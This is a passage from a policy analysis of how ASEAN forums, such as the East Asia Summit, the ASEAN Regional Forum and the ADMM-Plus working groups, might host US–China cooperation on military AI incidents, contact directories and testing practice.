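Trump did talk about AI in Manila that day, but with the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan). According to See (2026), in *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN*, he said the group would start an AI accelerator and spend more than $85 million to widen access to "trusted" AI in the region. On the eve of his arrival, Washington had issued a rule to curb China's remote use of AI servers in five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. American policy in Manila therefore treated AI as a contest with China, and any discussion of shared military risks would have had to compete with that message.

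### Who came, and who met whom

| Summit | United States | China | Next meeting of the two presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta, September 2023 | Kamala Harris, vice president | Li Qiang, premier | California, two months later |
| Vientiane, October 2024 | Antony Blinken, secretary of state | Li Qiang, premier | Lima, five weeks later |
| Kuala Lumpur, October 2025 | A delegate in place of Trump, who flew to Japan that day | Li Qiang, premier | South Korea, three days later |
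| Manila, November 2026 | A delegate in place of Trump, who arrived later that day | A delegate in place of Li, who left the day before | Shenzhen, two days later |

Other leaders stay away too. In 2025 India's foreign minister spoke for Prime Minister Narendra Modi (Jaishankar, 2025, *National Statement delivered by EAM Dr. S Jaishankar*). The Manila meeting was unusual because Chinese Premier Li and Trump were in the city within a day of each other and both missed it. Li returned to Beijing on 16 November (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese premier returns to Beijing after attending China-ASEAN Summit*). Trump landed the next afternoon, after the formal sessions had ended (Wong, 2026, *Trump turns brief Manila stop into pre-Shenzhen leverage haul*).

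The organisers had tried to prevent Trump's absence. A diplomatic source told See that they had moved the summit by a few days to suit his schedule. When he still arrived late, they kept ASEAN's leaders in Manila for a separate meeting with him. Gomez (2026), in *Southeast Asian leaders open annual summit*, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was due to travel with Trump. Rubio would therefore have missed the East Asia Summit too. Jiji Press's *Philippine Calls for Stronger Cooperation at East Asia Summit* (2026) confirms that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents were absent, but does not name their stand-ins. Li and Trump could not have met in Manila, and neither government announced talks between their delegates.

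Kuala Lumpur had been more productive, mostly because of talks held alongside the summit. Over the preceding weekend, while ASEAN's leaders gathered, Scott Bessent and He Lifeng held two days of trade talks in the city and prepared for the presidents' meeting in South Korea. They now run the AI dialogue, and could discuss an AI incident during a future ASEAN summit without putting it on the summit's agenda.

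### Can leaders settle what ministers cannot?

The history of US–China relations gives this claim some support, since it took the presidents to reach the Lima agreement and to reopen the military channels that Austin and Wei could not reopen.

Xi does not attend the East Asia Summit. China sends its premier, who has no seat on the Central Military Commission. Even if the US president attended every year, he would meet a Chinese official who cannot give orders to the PLA. In November 2022, Biden attended the summit in Phnom Penh with Li Keqiang, then China's premier. He had his long conversation with Xi the next day in Bali, before the G20 summit. In each of the four years since, the US and Chinese presidents have held their autumn meeting around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, which, like the G20, is not run by ASEAN.

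The general wording of the summit's texts is a smaller problem. The Lima agreement was also general, but it mattered because the two presidents had made it themselves. A modest but realistic role for the East Asia Summit would be to repeat such an agreement in a leaders' statement. This could widen support for the agreement and would give seventeen other governments a text to quote if either power went back on its word.

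### Foreign ministers on the sidelines

The ASEAN Regional Forum has a better record of bringing senior American and Chinese officials together. The US secretary of state met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, during the forum's annual gathering in Jakarta in 2023, Vientiane in 2024 and Kuala Lumpur in 2025.

When Blinken and Wang met in Jakarta, China was still refusing most military contact, and the two countries' defence ministers had managed only a handshake a month earlier. Days before the meeting, Microsoft had disclosed that hackers based in China had broken into email accounts at American government agencies. Blinken raised the breach with Wang in person on the sidelines of the regional forum. However, the diplomats already had a direct channel, since Blinken had visited Beijing that June.

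Blinken and Wang were both in Phnom Penh for the ASEAN Regional Forum on 5 August 2022, the day China cancelled its military talks with the United States. Both had the authority to talk, but they did not hold a bilateral meeting because Beijing did not want one.

### The directory of cyber contacts

The forum's participants have discussed information security for more than a decade. China and Malaysia held a workshop on it in Beijing in 2013. A 2015 work plan proposed that governments name senior policy officials who could contact one another in real time about incidents that might affect regional security. In 2017 the ministers created a regular meeting on the subject. Japan, Malaysia and Singapore co-chaired the first one in Kuala Lumpur in April 2018. A study group prepares confidence-building measures for the meeting, including the directory of contact points, which Australia and Malaysia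 promoted.

If malicious software shut down a port in Vietnam and engineers traced it to a server in another country, the two countries' technical teams would normally deal with the server. If Vietnamese officials suspected that a government was behind the attack, they could look up the other country's policy contact in the directory and ask for an explanation before accusing anyone in public. The contact would then have to find the agency that knew the answer. The directory only lists contacts, and no government has to investigate or reply.

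Joining the directory is voluntary. Its entries are for governments, not the public, so outsiders cannot easily judge how complete it is or how often anyone has relied on it in an emergency. The United Nations opened a similar global directory in 2024, and more than a hundred governments have joined. The UN directory lists diplomatic and technical contacts separately, and its managers send test messages to see who answers.

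A directory for military AI incidents would be cheap and fairly easy to set up. Each government would name a diplomat and a defence office staffed at all hours. Participants would not have to define AI first if they agreed to use the directory whenever uncrewed or automated equipment behaved in a way its owner had not intended. North Korea is a member of the forum, so some governments might prefer to give an office telephone number instead of an officer's name. The forum has no known ministerial statement on military AI, but its regular meeting on information security could consider the idea without one.

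The United States and China would gain less from the directory than their neighbours would. The two militaries already know how to reach each other, and their presidents have agreed on a separate AI incident channel. Either side could still refuse to answer, as China did with the balloon call. But if an unmarked drone boat washed up in Vietnam, officials in Hanoi could use the directory to ask Washington and Beijing whether either owned it. They could also pass one power's reply to the other if the two were not speaking.

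### The two forums on the four tests

On the first test, the Regional Forum has one advantage over the leaders' East Asia Summit, because it brings China's foreign minister, whose officials would probably negotiate a text. His ministry speaks for China on arms control, including at the 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña. Wang also sits on the Communist Party's Politburo, which Defence Minister Dong does not. But a diplomat would still need the PLA's agreement before promising how its drones would behave.

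Both forums exclude the press after the opening remarks, but the United States and China would still need sideline meetings to talk privately, as they would in Singapore and at the ADMM-Plus. The East Asia Summit does best on the third test, because both countries have repeatedly accepted its statements on single subjects.

Follow-up is weak, with a recent exception. On 10 July 2026 the Philippines and Australia held a scenario exercise in Bandung, Indonesia, on carrying out the disaster statement that the leaders had adopted nine months earlier. Experts and the ambassadors from Jakarta took part and looked for gaps in their arrangements. In September 2025 Malaysia, Indonesia and Australia had held a workshop for officials on conflict prevention and crisis management. Sponsors of an AI statement could plan a similar exercise from the start. They might give the American and Chinese participants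 a drone-collision scenario and a directory of contacts, and time how long each took to find someone who could explain what the drone had done.

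## Experts' working groups and Singapore's 2027 chairmanship

The ADMM-Plus has seven experts' working groups, and American and Chinese delegates have attended them since 2011. If an American drone struck a Chinese ship, the specialists trying to explain it to each other might already have met in one of these groups. In November 2022, three months after China cancelled its regular military talks with the United States, both countries were due to join the cyber security group's online exercise. No group works mainly on AI. But the current cycle ends in 2027, when Singapore chairs the forum, and the next co-chairs will then plan three more years of work.

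### How a working group runs

The ministers chose five subjects for the working groups in 2010, then added mine clearance in 2013 and cyber security in 2016, according to ASEAN's account of the forum. An ASEAN member and a Plus country co-chair each group for about three years. They set its objectives at the start of the cycle, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Meeting of 16th ADMM-Plus EWG on Counter Terrorism*. A typical group meets about twice a year, holds a tabletop exercise in which officers talk through an imaginary crisis, and often ends the cycle with a field exercise. Malaysia and India, which lead the counter-terrorism group from 2024 to 2027, planned a tabletop exercise in Malaysia for 2026 and a field exercise in India for 2027.

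The groups report their progress to a panel of defence officials from all the member countries, who help prepare the meetings of senior officials and then of ministers. A group can recommend policy but needs higher-level approval for its plans. If an American and a Chinese officer worked out a rule for drones in a working group, they would still have to persuade their own ministries and seventeen other governments before it became ADMM-Plus policy. The two countries could, however, use the idea in their own talks without ADMM-Plus approval.

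China and the United States have both led experts' working groups. Sitau and Abdul Ghafor (2011) reported in *Brunei* that China and Vietnam co-chaired the disaster relief group's first meeting, in Beijing in November 2011, and that the United States attended. In early 2023 the United States led the maritime security group with Thailand, according to The Diplomat's *ADMM-Plus Experts' Working Groups*.

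The choice of co-chairs can also keep members away. Russia and Myanmar led the counter-terrorism group before India and Malaysia took over, according to The Statesman. Australia and New Zealand refused to attend a meeting the group held in Moscow in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A programme on military AI would probably do best under two countries acceptable to both Washington and Beijing, such as Singapore and New Zealand.

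Officers in these groups also speak in front of observers from outside the nineteen members. For the 2024–2027 cycle, ASEAN admitted observers from countries including Canada, France and Germany, according to the ADMM's Kuala Lumpur declaration. A PLA officer may be reluctant to tell so many countries how often a Chinese system fails.

### The cyber security group

Voltaire Gazmin, then the Philippine defence secretary, proposed a cyber security group to ASEAN's ministers in November 2015. The ministers approved it the following May, as Parameswaran (2016) reported in *ASEAN Defense Chiefs Agree to New Cybersecurity Group*. The group first met in Manila in July 2017, twenty months after Gazmin's proposal, with the Philippines and New Zealand as its first co-chairs. ASEAN's ministers created the group on their own authority, but each Plus country could decide whether to send anyone.

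The United States and China both attended the experts' working group meeting. Slides by Lomeda, a retired Philippine brigadier general who co-chaired the group, show that the organisers in Manila split the delegates into three discussions, so the American and Chinese delegations did not have to work on the same question. The Chinese discussed awareness of cyber threats with delegates from Australia, India and three ASEAN countries. The Americans joined delegates from Russia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam to discuss ways for armed forces to cooperate.

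At the next meeting, in Wellington that November, delegates found that they understood legal and command terms differently, particularly when applying cyber law to military operations, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 1st ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2018). For example, an officer who calls any theft of data an "attack" will report it very differently from one who uses the word only for physical damage. Delegates suggested a glossary and a legal manual of their own. The co-chairs also planned to work on how officers should report urgent cyber problems to senior leaders.

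The ADMM's list of the group's work includes the glossary, a directory of contacts, a web portal, a tabletop exercise, training and a cyber security framework, but not the legal manual. By March 2019 the directory held 32 contacts from 16 of the 18 countries then in the forum, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 2nd ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2019). An early version of the directory in Lomeda's slides gave an email address for China but no name or office, so a foreign officer sending an urgent question would not have known who would read it.

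South Korea and Malaysia led the group next. They planned an online exercise for 17 November 2022 in which pairs of countries would analyse malicious software and trace an intrusion into a Windows computer. South Korea's defence ministry said the exercise would be the first international cyber training to include the United States, China and Russia, as Yang reported in *Cybersecurity Exercise with First Simultaneous Participation of the US and China*. Yang wrote before the event, so the article is better evidence of what the governments had agreed to than of who took part.

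A year later, 17 of the group's 18 members trained in person in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea hosts ASEAN-Plus cybersecurity training* (2023). At least one of the United States and China must therefore have taken part, and quite possibly both did. The training took place the week before Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact.

This is some of the better evidence that a regional forum can keep going after China closes direct channels. Beijing cancels bilateral talks partly to show Washington its displeasure, but skipping an exercise run by South Korea and Malaysia would mostly have annoyed the hosts. Such an exercise is of limited use in a crisis, however, because the specialists who trace an intrusion have no authority to explain a missile launch or call back a drone.

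### American and Chinese forces in the same exercises

| Exercise | Subject | US–China relations at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei, June 2013 | Disaster relief and military medicine | Obama and Xi had just met in California |
| Brunei to Singapore, May 2016 | Maritime security and counter-terrorism | China had just refused an American aircraft carrier a visit to Hong Kong |
| Busan to Singapore, spring 2019 | Maritime security | The two countries were in a tariff war |
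| Online, November 2022 (as planned) | Cyber security | China had cut its regular military talks |
| Indonesia, September 2026 | Disaster relief, military medicine and cyber security | Trump and Xi met in Washington that month |

The forces have thus trained in the same exercises in bad years as well as good ones. The early exercises were large, with more than 3,000 people in Brunei in 2013 and a similar number, with 18 ships, in 2016. The exercises required little trust between the two militaries. Organisers can give an American destroyer and a Chinese one separate tasks, and both crews will have practised beforehand. The two governments also have little to hide on the subjects covered, such as treating the injured or boarding a hijacked ship.

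Trident Resolve, the September 2026 exercise, comes closest to what a programme on AI would need, because it combined disaster relief with cyber security. An organiser could add a mapping tool or a search drone to a similar exercise without changing its purpose.

### The cyber centre in Singapore

Each working group gets a new pair of leaders every three years, and they may have other interests. ASEAN's defence ministers have a more permanent body in the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence, which Singapore hosts. The ministers approved the centre in 2021, and its office opened in July 2023. Its staff report on cyber threats and disinformation to the region's defence ministries and help them exchange details of malicious software. ASEAN (2026) lists the centre in its latest cyber security strategy.

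The centre could maintain whatever a working group produced on AI. Its staff could update a glossary, check that telephone numbers in a directory still worked, and collect short accounts of accidents with automated equipment. Captain James Ramon of the Philippine armed forces told the NADI meeting in Pattaya in 2025 that ASEAN should use the centre to detect and respond to AI threats. In its final recommendations, the meeting also asked the ministers to bring AI security into the centre's work.

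The centre belongs to the ADMM, so neither the United States nor China has a say in running it. That is an advantage for keeping a list up to date, but less attractive if a government has to send the centre details of a failed drone. Beijing would wonder whether the Americans might see them, because Singapore buys much of its most advanced equipment from the United States. The centre should therefore probably start with information that both militaries have already made public.

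### Who has proposed work on AI

The Penang statement of February 2025 encouraged all the working groups to take up AI, and researchers have since suggested how. Abdul Rahman of RSIS proposes that officers in a maritime exercise use AI to study vessels' behaviour and predict intent, and use sea drones to search a wide area. He says officials could draw on that experience to develop arrangements for giving notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. He also wants officials to test whether drones are useful in coordinated patrols.

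Predicting a vessel's intentions would be a particularly good subject for an American and a Chinese officer to discuss. Software might mark a fishing boat as a smuggler because its tracking signal has stopped and it has changed course, when its battery has died and it is avoiding a storm. Both officers would see how software relying on a reasonable pattern made a wrong guess. The same kind of error could lead an intelligence system to mistake a military exercise for an attack, but the officers could discuss the fishing boat without mentioning their own systems.

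Other speakers at the NADI meeting made similar proposals. Brigadier General Pranoto of Indonesia suggested pilot projects in military medicine and disaster relief, with tabletop exercises and shared data. Christine Lisette Castillo of the Philippines' National Defense College wanted cooperation on software that predicts incidents at sea. These proposals come from Southeast Asian researchers and officers. No American or Chinese official has publicly made a similar one for the ADMM-Plus, so it is uncertain whether either military would take part.

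Some participants wanted a separate group on AI, but setting one up would probably be slow. If a minister proposed it in February 2027 and it took as long to set up as the cyber group did, it would first meet in October 2028. ASEAN's ministers have also shown more interest in streamlining the existing groups than in adding to them. They adopted a paper on streamlining in 2017, listed in ASEAN's *ADMM-Plus Concept Papers*. In October 2025 they updated the groups' structure, according to InDiplomacy, but the number stayed at seven. Adding AI to the cyber group's plan for the next cycle would be quicker, and that group already has members who understand software.

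### What American law allows

The 1999 law on contact with the PLA is section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for the following year. It forbids the US defence secretary to authorise any exchange that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects. They are:

- force projection
- nuclear operations
- advanced combined-arms and joint combat
- advanced logistics
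- defence against chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
- military space operations
- other advanced capabilities
- arms sales and military technology transfers
- classified or restricted information
- access to Pentagon laboratories

"Other advanced capabilities" is broad enough to cover almost any military use of AI, but the law bans an exchange only if it would inappropriately expose something and create a risk. The defence secretary decides whether it would, and so could allow a good deal of discussion of AI safety or cite the law to refuse it. The exemption for humanitarian exercises also covers search and rescue.

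The Pentagon has sometimes read the law generously, allowing China's navy to take part in RIMPAC, the large American-led exercise around Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016. It withdrew China's invitation in 2018, and Congress then barred China from future exercises until it met conditions that included ending its build-up of reefs in the South China Sea and removing its weapons from them. Congress could impose a similar ban on a working group on AI if members thought American officers were teaching the PLA something useful.

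PLA officers are also restricted by China's state secrets law, which covers the activities of the armed forces very broadly. After the recent purges, few officers will want to test its limits. An American delegation can check a draft presentation against a published list, but a Chinese officer is more likely to have to ask a superior, for whom refusing is the safest choice.

### An illustration: one cycle of work on AI

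No government has proposed the programme below. It shows what the cyber group could attempt between 2027 and 2030 if its members agreed.

| Stage | Task | What each military would disclose | Why it might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | A glossary of about thirty terms | Its public definitions, and how it applies them to a few invented systems | A definition could later decide which weapons a rule covers |
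| First year | Contact points | An office that answers at any hour when automated equipment misbehaves | A reply could amount to an admission of fault |
| Second year | A comparison of testing practices | The order of its tests, who approves a system, and when it repeats the tests | Knowledge of how a system fails would help an enemy defeat it |
| Third year | A tabletop exercise | Who would make each decision, and roughly how fast | The answers could reveal how its command system works |

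The glossary would be the easiest task legally, because both militaries could work from published documents. American and Chinese scholars have already produced one in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The group would do better to argue about examples than about abstract definitions. It could describe a patrol drone that selects a target and fires unless an officer stops it within ten seconds, then ask each country whether the drone is "autonomous" and whether a human "controls" it. China might answer no to the first question because it defines autonomous weapons narrowly. The group could print both countries' answers side by side in the glossary.

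The group could build on the link between ASEAN's defence ministries to set up contact points. As ASEAN's ministers prepared to launch the link's first phase in 2016, they declared it a "permanent, rapid, reliable and confidential means of communication" (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2016). ASEAN (2019) later set out how to extend it to the Plus countries, with secure email in subsequent phases. Each military would name an office, as in the directory suggested for the ASEAN Regional Forum, but would also have to decide what that office may say. If its officers need permission from Beijing or Washington to confirm that a drone is theirs, the other side may act before they reply.

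The comparison of testing practices would be the most likely to fail. Engineers learn how a system behaves by finding the conditions in which it breaks down, such as fog, jamming or a type of ship missing from its training data, and an enemy would want to create those conditions. American lawyers could also object that the discussion exposed "other advanced capabilities". The two militaries could avoid most of these problems by describing their procedures and leaving out the results. An American officer might explain that the Pentagon tests a system again after a major software change, and ask whether the PLA does the same. If the PLA did not, American commanders would learn that a Chinese drone might behave differently from one month to the next.

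If even that proved too sensitive, the group could instead compare tools that find passable roads after a flood. The officers would still have to explain how they counted errors, which is a large part of any discussion of testing.

A disaster would also suit the tabletop exercise, partly because of the humanitarian exemption. In one possible scenario, a typhoon hits an invented island, and American and Chinese ships bring aid. A Chinese mapping tool marks a collapsed bridge as intact, and both forces send trucks towards it. Then an American drone searching for survivors loses contact with its operator and flies towards a Chinese hospital ship. The organisers would ask each delegation whom it would call, what it could tell the other side, and who could order the drone down. They could run the exercise again with the contact points out of service.

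American lawyers might still object if the drone in the scenario carried weapons. Officers on both sides would probably give the textbook answer rather than the one they expected to hear in a real emergency. That would still be useful, because neither military has publicly told the other even that much.

This programme would not cover nuclear command. The American law explicitly lists nuclear operations, China would refuse to discuss them in front of seventeen other governments, and the cyber group has no mandate to address them.

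### Singapore's year in the chair

Officials from all the ADMM-Plus countries, including the United States and China, discussed the co-chairs for 2027 to 2030 at an online meeting in May 2026, according to The Star. Radyo Pilipinas' *ADSOM-Plus Working Group reviews progress on defense initiatives* (2026) reports that they returned to the subject on 9 June. The pairs of co-chairs may therefore be settled before Singapore becomes chair. But the new co-chairs still have to write their plans, and Singapore's officials will chair the meetings that receive them.

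The month in which the groups will change co-chairs is unclear. ASEAN's 2016 *Provisional Agenda* dated an earlier cycle from April 2017 to April 2020, but the pandemic then disrupted the schedule, and the counter-terrorism group still has a field exercise to hold in India in 2027. A government that wants AI in the next cycle should speak to the incoming co-chairs early in the year, before they commit to other work.

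Singapore has not announced military AI as a priority for its 2027 chairmanship. When Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing accepted the chair in Cebu, he spoke of keeping the two meetings relevant to current and emerging challenges. He also called for "an overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties", according to AsiaOne. Plurilateral ties involve several countries but not all, which suggests that Chan would be content for a few willing members to start something that the rest could join later.

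Singapore's record is more encouraging than its announcements. In 2021 its defence ministry adopted four principles for its own use of AI, which should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Responsible use requires that a system have a well-defined purpose and that its developers and users remain accountable for the outcome. A reliable system has passed tests suited to its intended use. A robust one can withstand cyber attacks and attempts to deceive it, and a safe one does not endanger nearby people or equipment when something goes wrong. The principles are short and do not say when a person must approve the use of force. But the principles on reliability and robustness are about testing, so Singapore could offer its own test procedures as the first example in a comparison, so that neither the United States nor China has to go first.

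Singapore also hosted the REAIM consultation for Asia in February 2024, then co-hosted that year's summit. Its officials know the subject and the people who work on it. Beijing may hold that experience against Singapore, along with its support for the American-led political declaration on military AI. Language from Penang would be a safer starting point for the ADMM-Plus than a REAIM text.

Singapore has also got a military safety text through ASEAN before. When it last chaired the ADMM-Plus, in 2018, ASEAN's ministers adopted the guidelines on military aircraft that it had campaigned for.

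### Hegseth's framework

Singapore's defence ministry also says that, as chair in 2027, it "looks forward to facilitating" the US–ASEAN defence framework that Hegseth proposed in Cebu. This task could complicate Singapore's dealings with China. Hegseth called for better maritime awareness (knowing which vessels are where) and advanced naval coordination, according to CNA's *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026). Washington has given no details, but the framework should take shape in 2027, when ASEAN and the United States mark fifty years of relations.

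Cepeda (2026), in *Singapore to steer 'mutually beneficial' US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, collected other governments' responses to the framework. The Philippines was the warmest, and Teodoro called a "robust US presence" necessary for peace in the region. Malaysia's Khaled looked forward to the framework but said his country's approach had "never been about choosing sides". Thailand called it a positive step that must not deepen divisions or worsen strategic competition. Indonesia had not responded publicly, although in Cebu its deputy defence minister stressed ASEAN's unity and centrality.

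Any framework that all eleven members accept is therefore likely to be modest. Gregory Poling of CSIS told Cepeda that his best guess was a plan to "knit together" existing American training, arms sales and other help. The analysts Cepeda interviewed did not expect a collective defence arrangement.

Even a modest plan carries a risk for Singapore. Chinese scholars complained after Cebu that the ADMM-Plus was becoming a place to build blocs against China, and if Singapore negotiated a US–ASEAN framework as chair, they would have a better example of this than any they had in 2026. Collin Koh of RSIS told Cepeda that Singapore's close defence ties with the United States put it in a sensitive position. In May, for example, Chan thanked Hegseth for allowing Singapore's forces to train in the United States and for their access to American technology, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's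 *US Secretary of War Meets with Minister for Defence* (2026).

The framework's contents matter more than its title. China has tolerated American training programmes in Southeast Asia for decades. Maritime awareness is more sensitive, because navies increasingly use AI to pick out suspicious vessels among thousands of radar and satellite tracks. If the framework gave Southeast Asian navies American software for this, many of the vessels they tracked would be Chinese. Singapore would then be helping to spread American military AI while asking PLA officers to discuss the dangers of military AI in a separate meeting.

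The framework could also help. Hegseth reportedly skipped the ADMM-Plus session in Cebu, and he will have more reason to attend in 2027 if Singapore has an agreement ready for him. If he does, China, which left him alone with the region's ministers at the Shangri-La Dialogue, may prefer not to do so again. Washington is also more likely to let its officers join an AI programme led by a government it trusts with US technology.

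Singapore seems to have recognised this difficulty. In its reply to Cepeda, the defence ministry described the framework as one of several arrangements with outside partners and pointed to ASEAN's maritime exercises with China, India and Russia as well as the United States. Singapore also has ties with the PLA, including a 2023 agreement to set up a defence hotline. It could best protect itself by offering China something of similar standing early in the year, such as a joint exercise or the lead in part of a working group's programme. If Chinese officers had helped to plan the AI work before the American framework was ready, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss that work as an American project.
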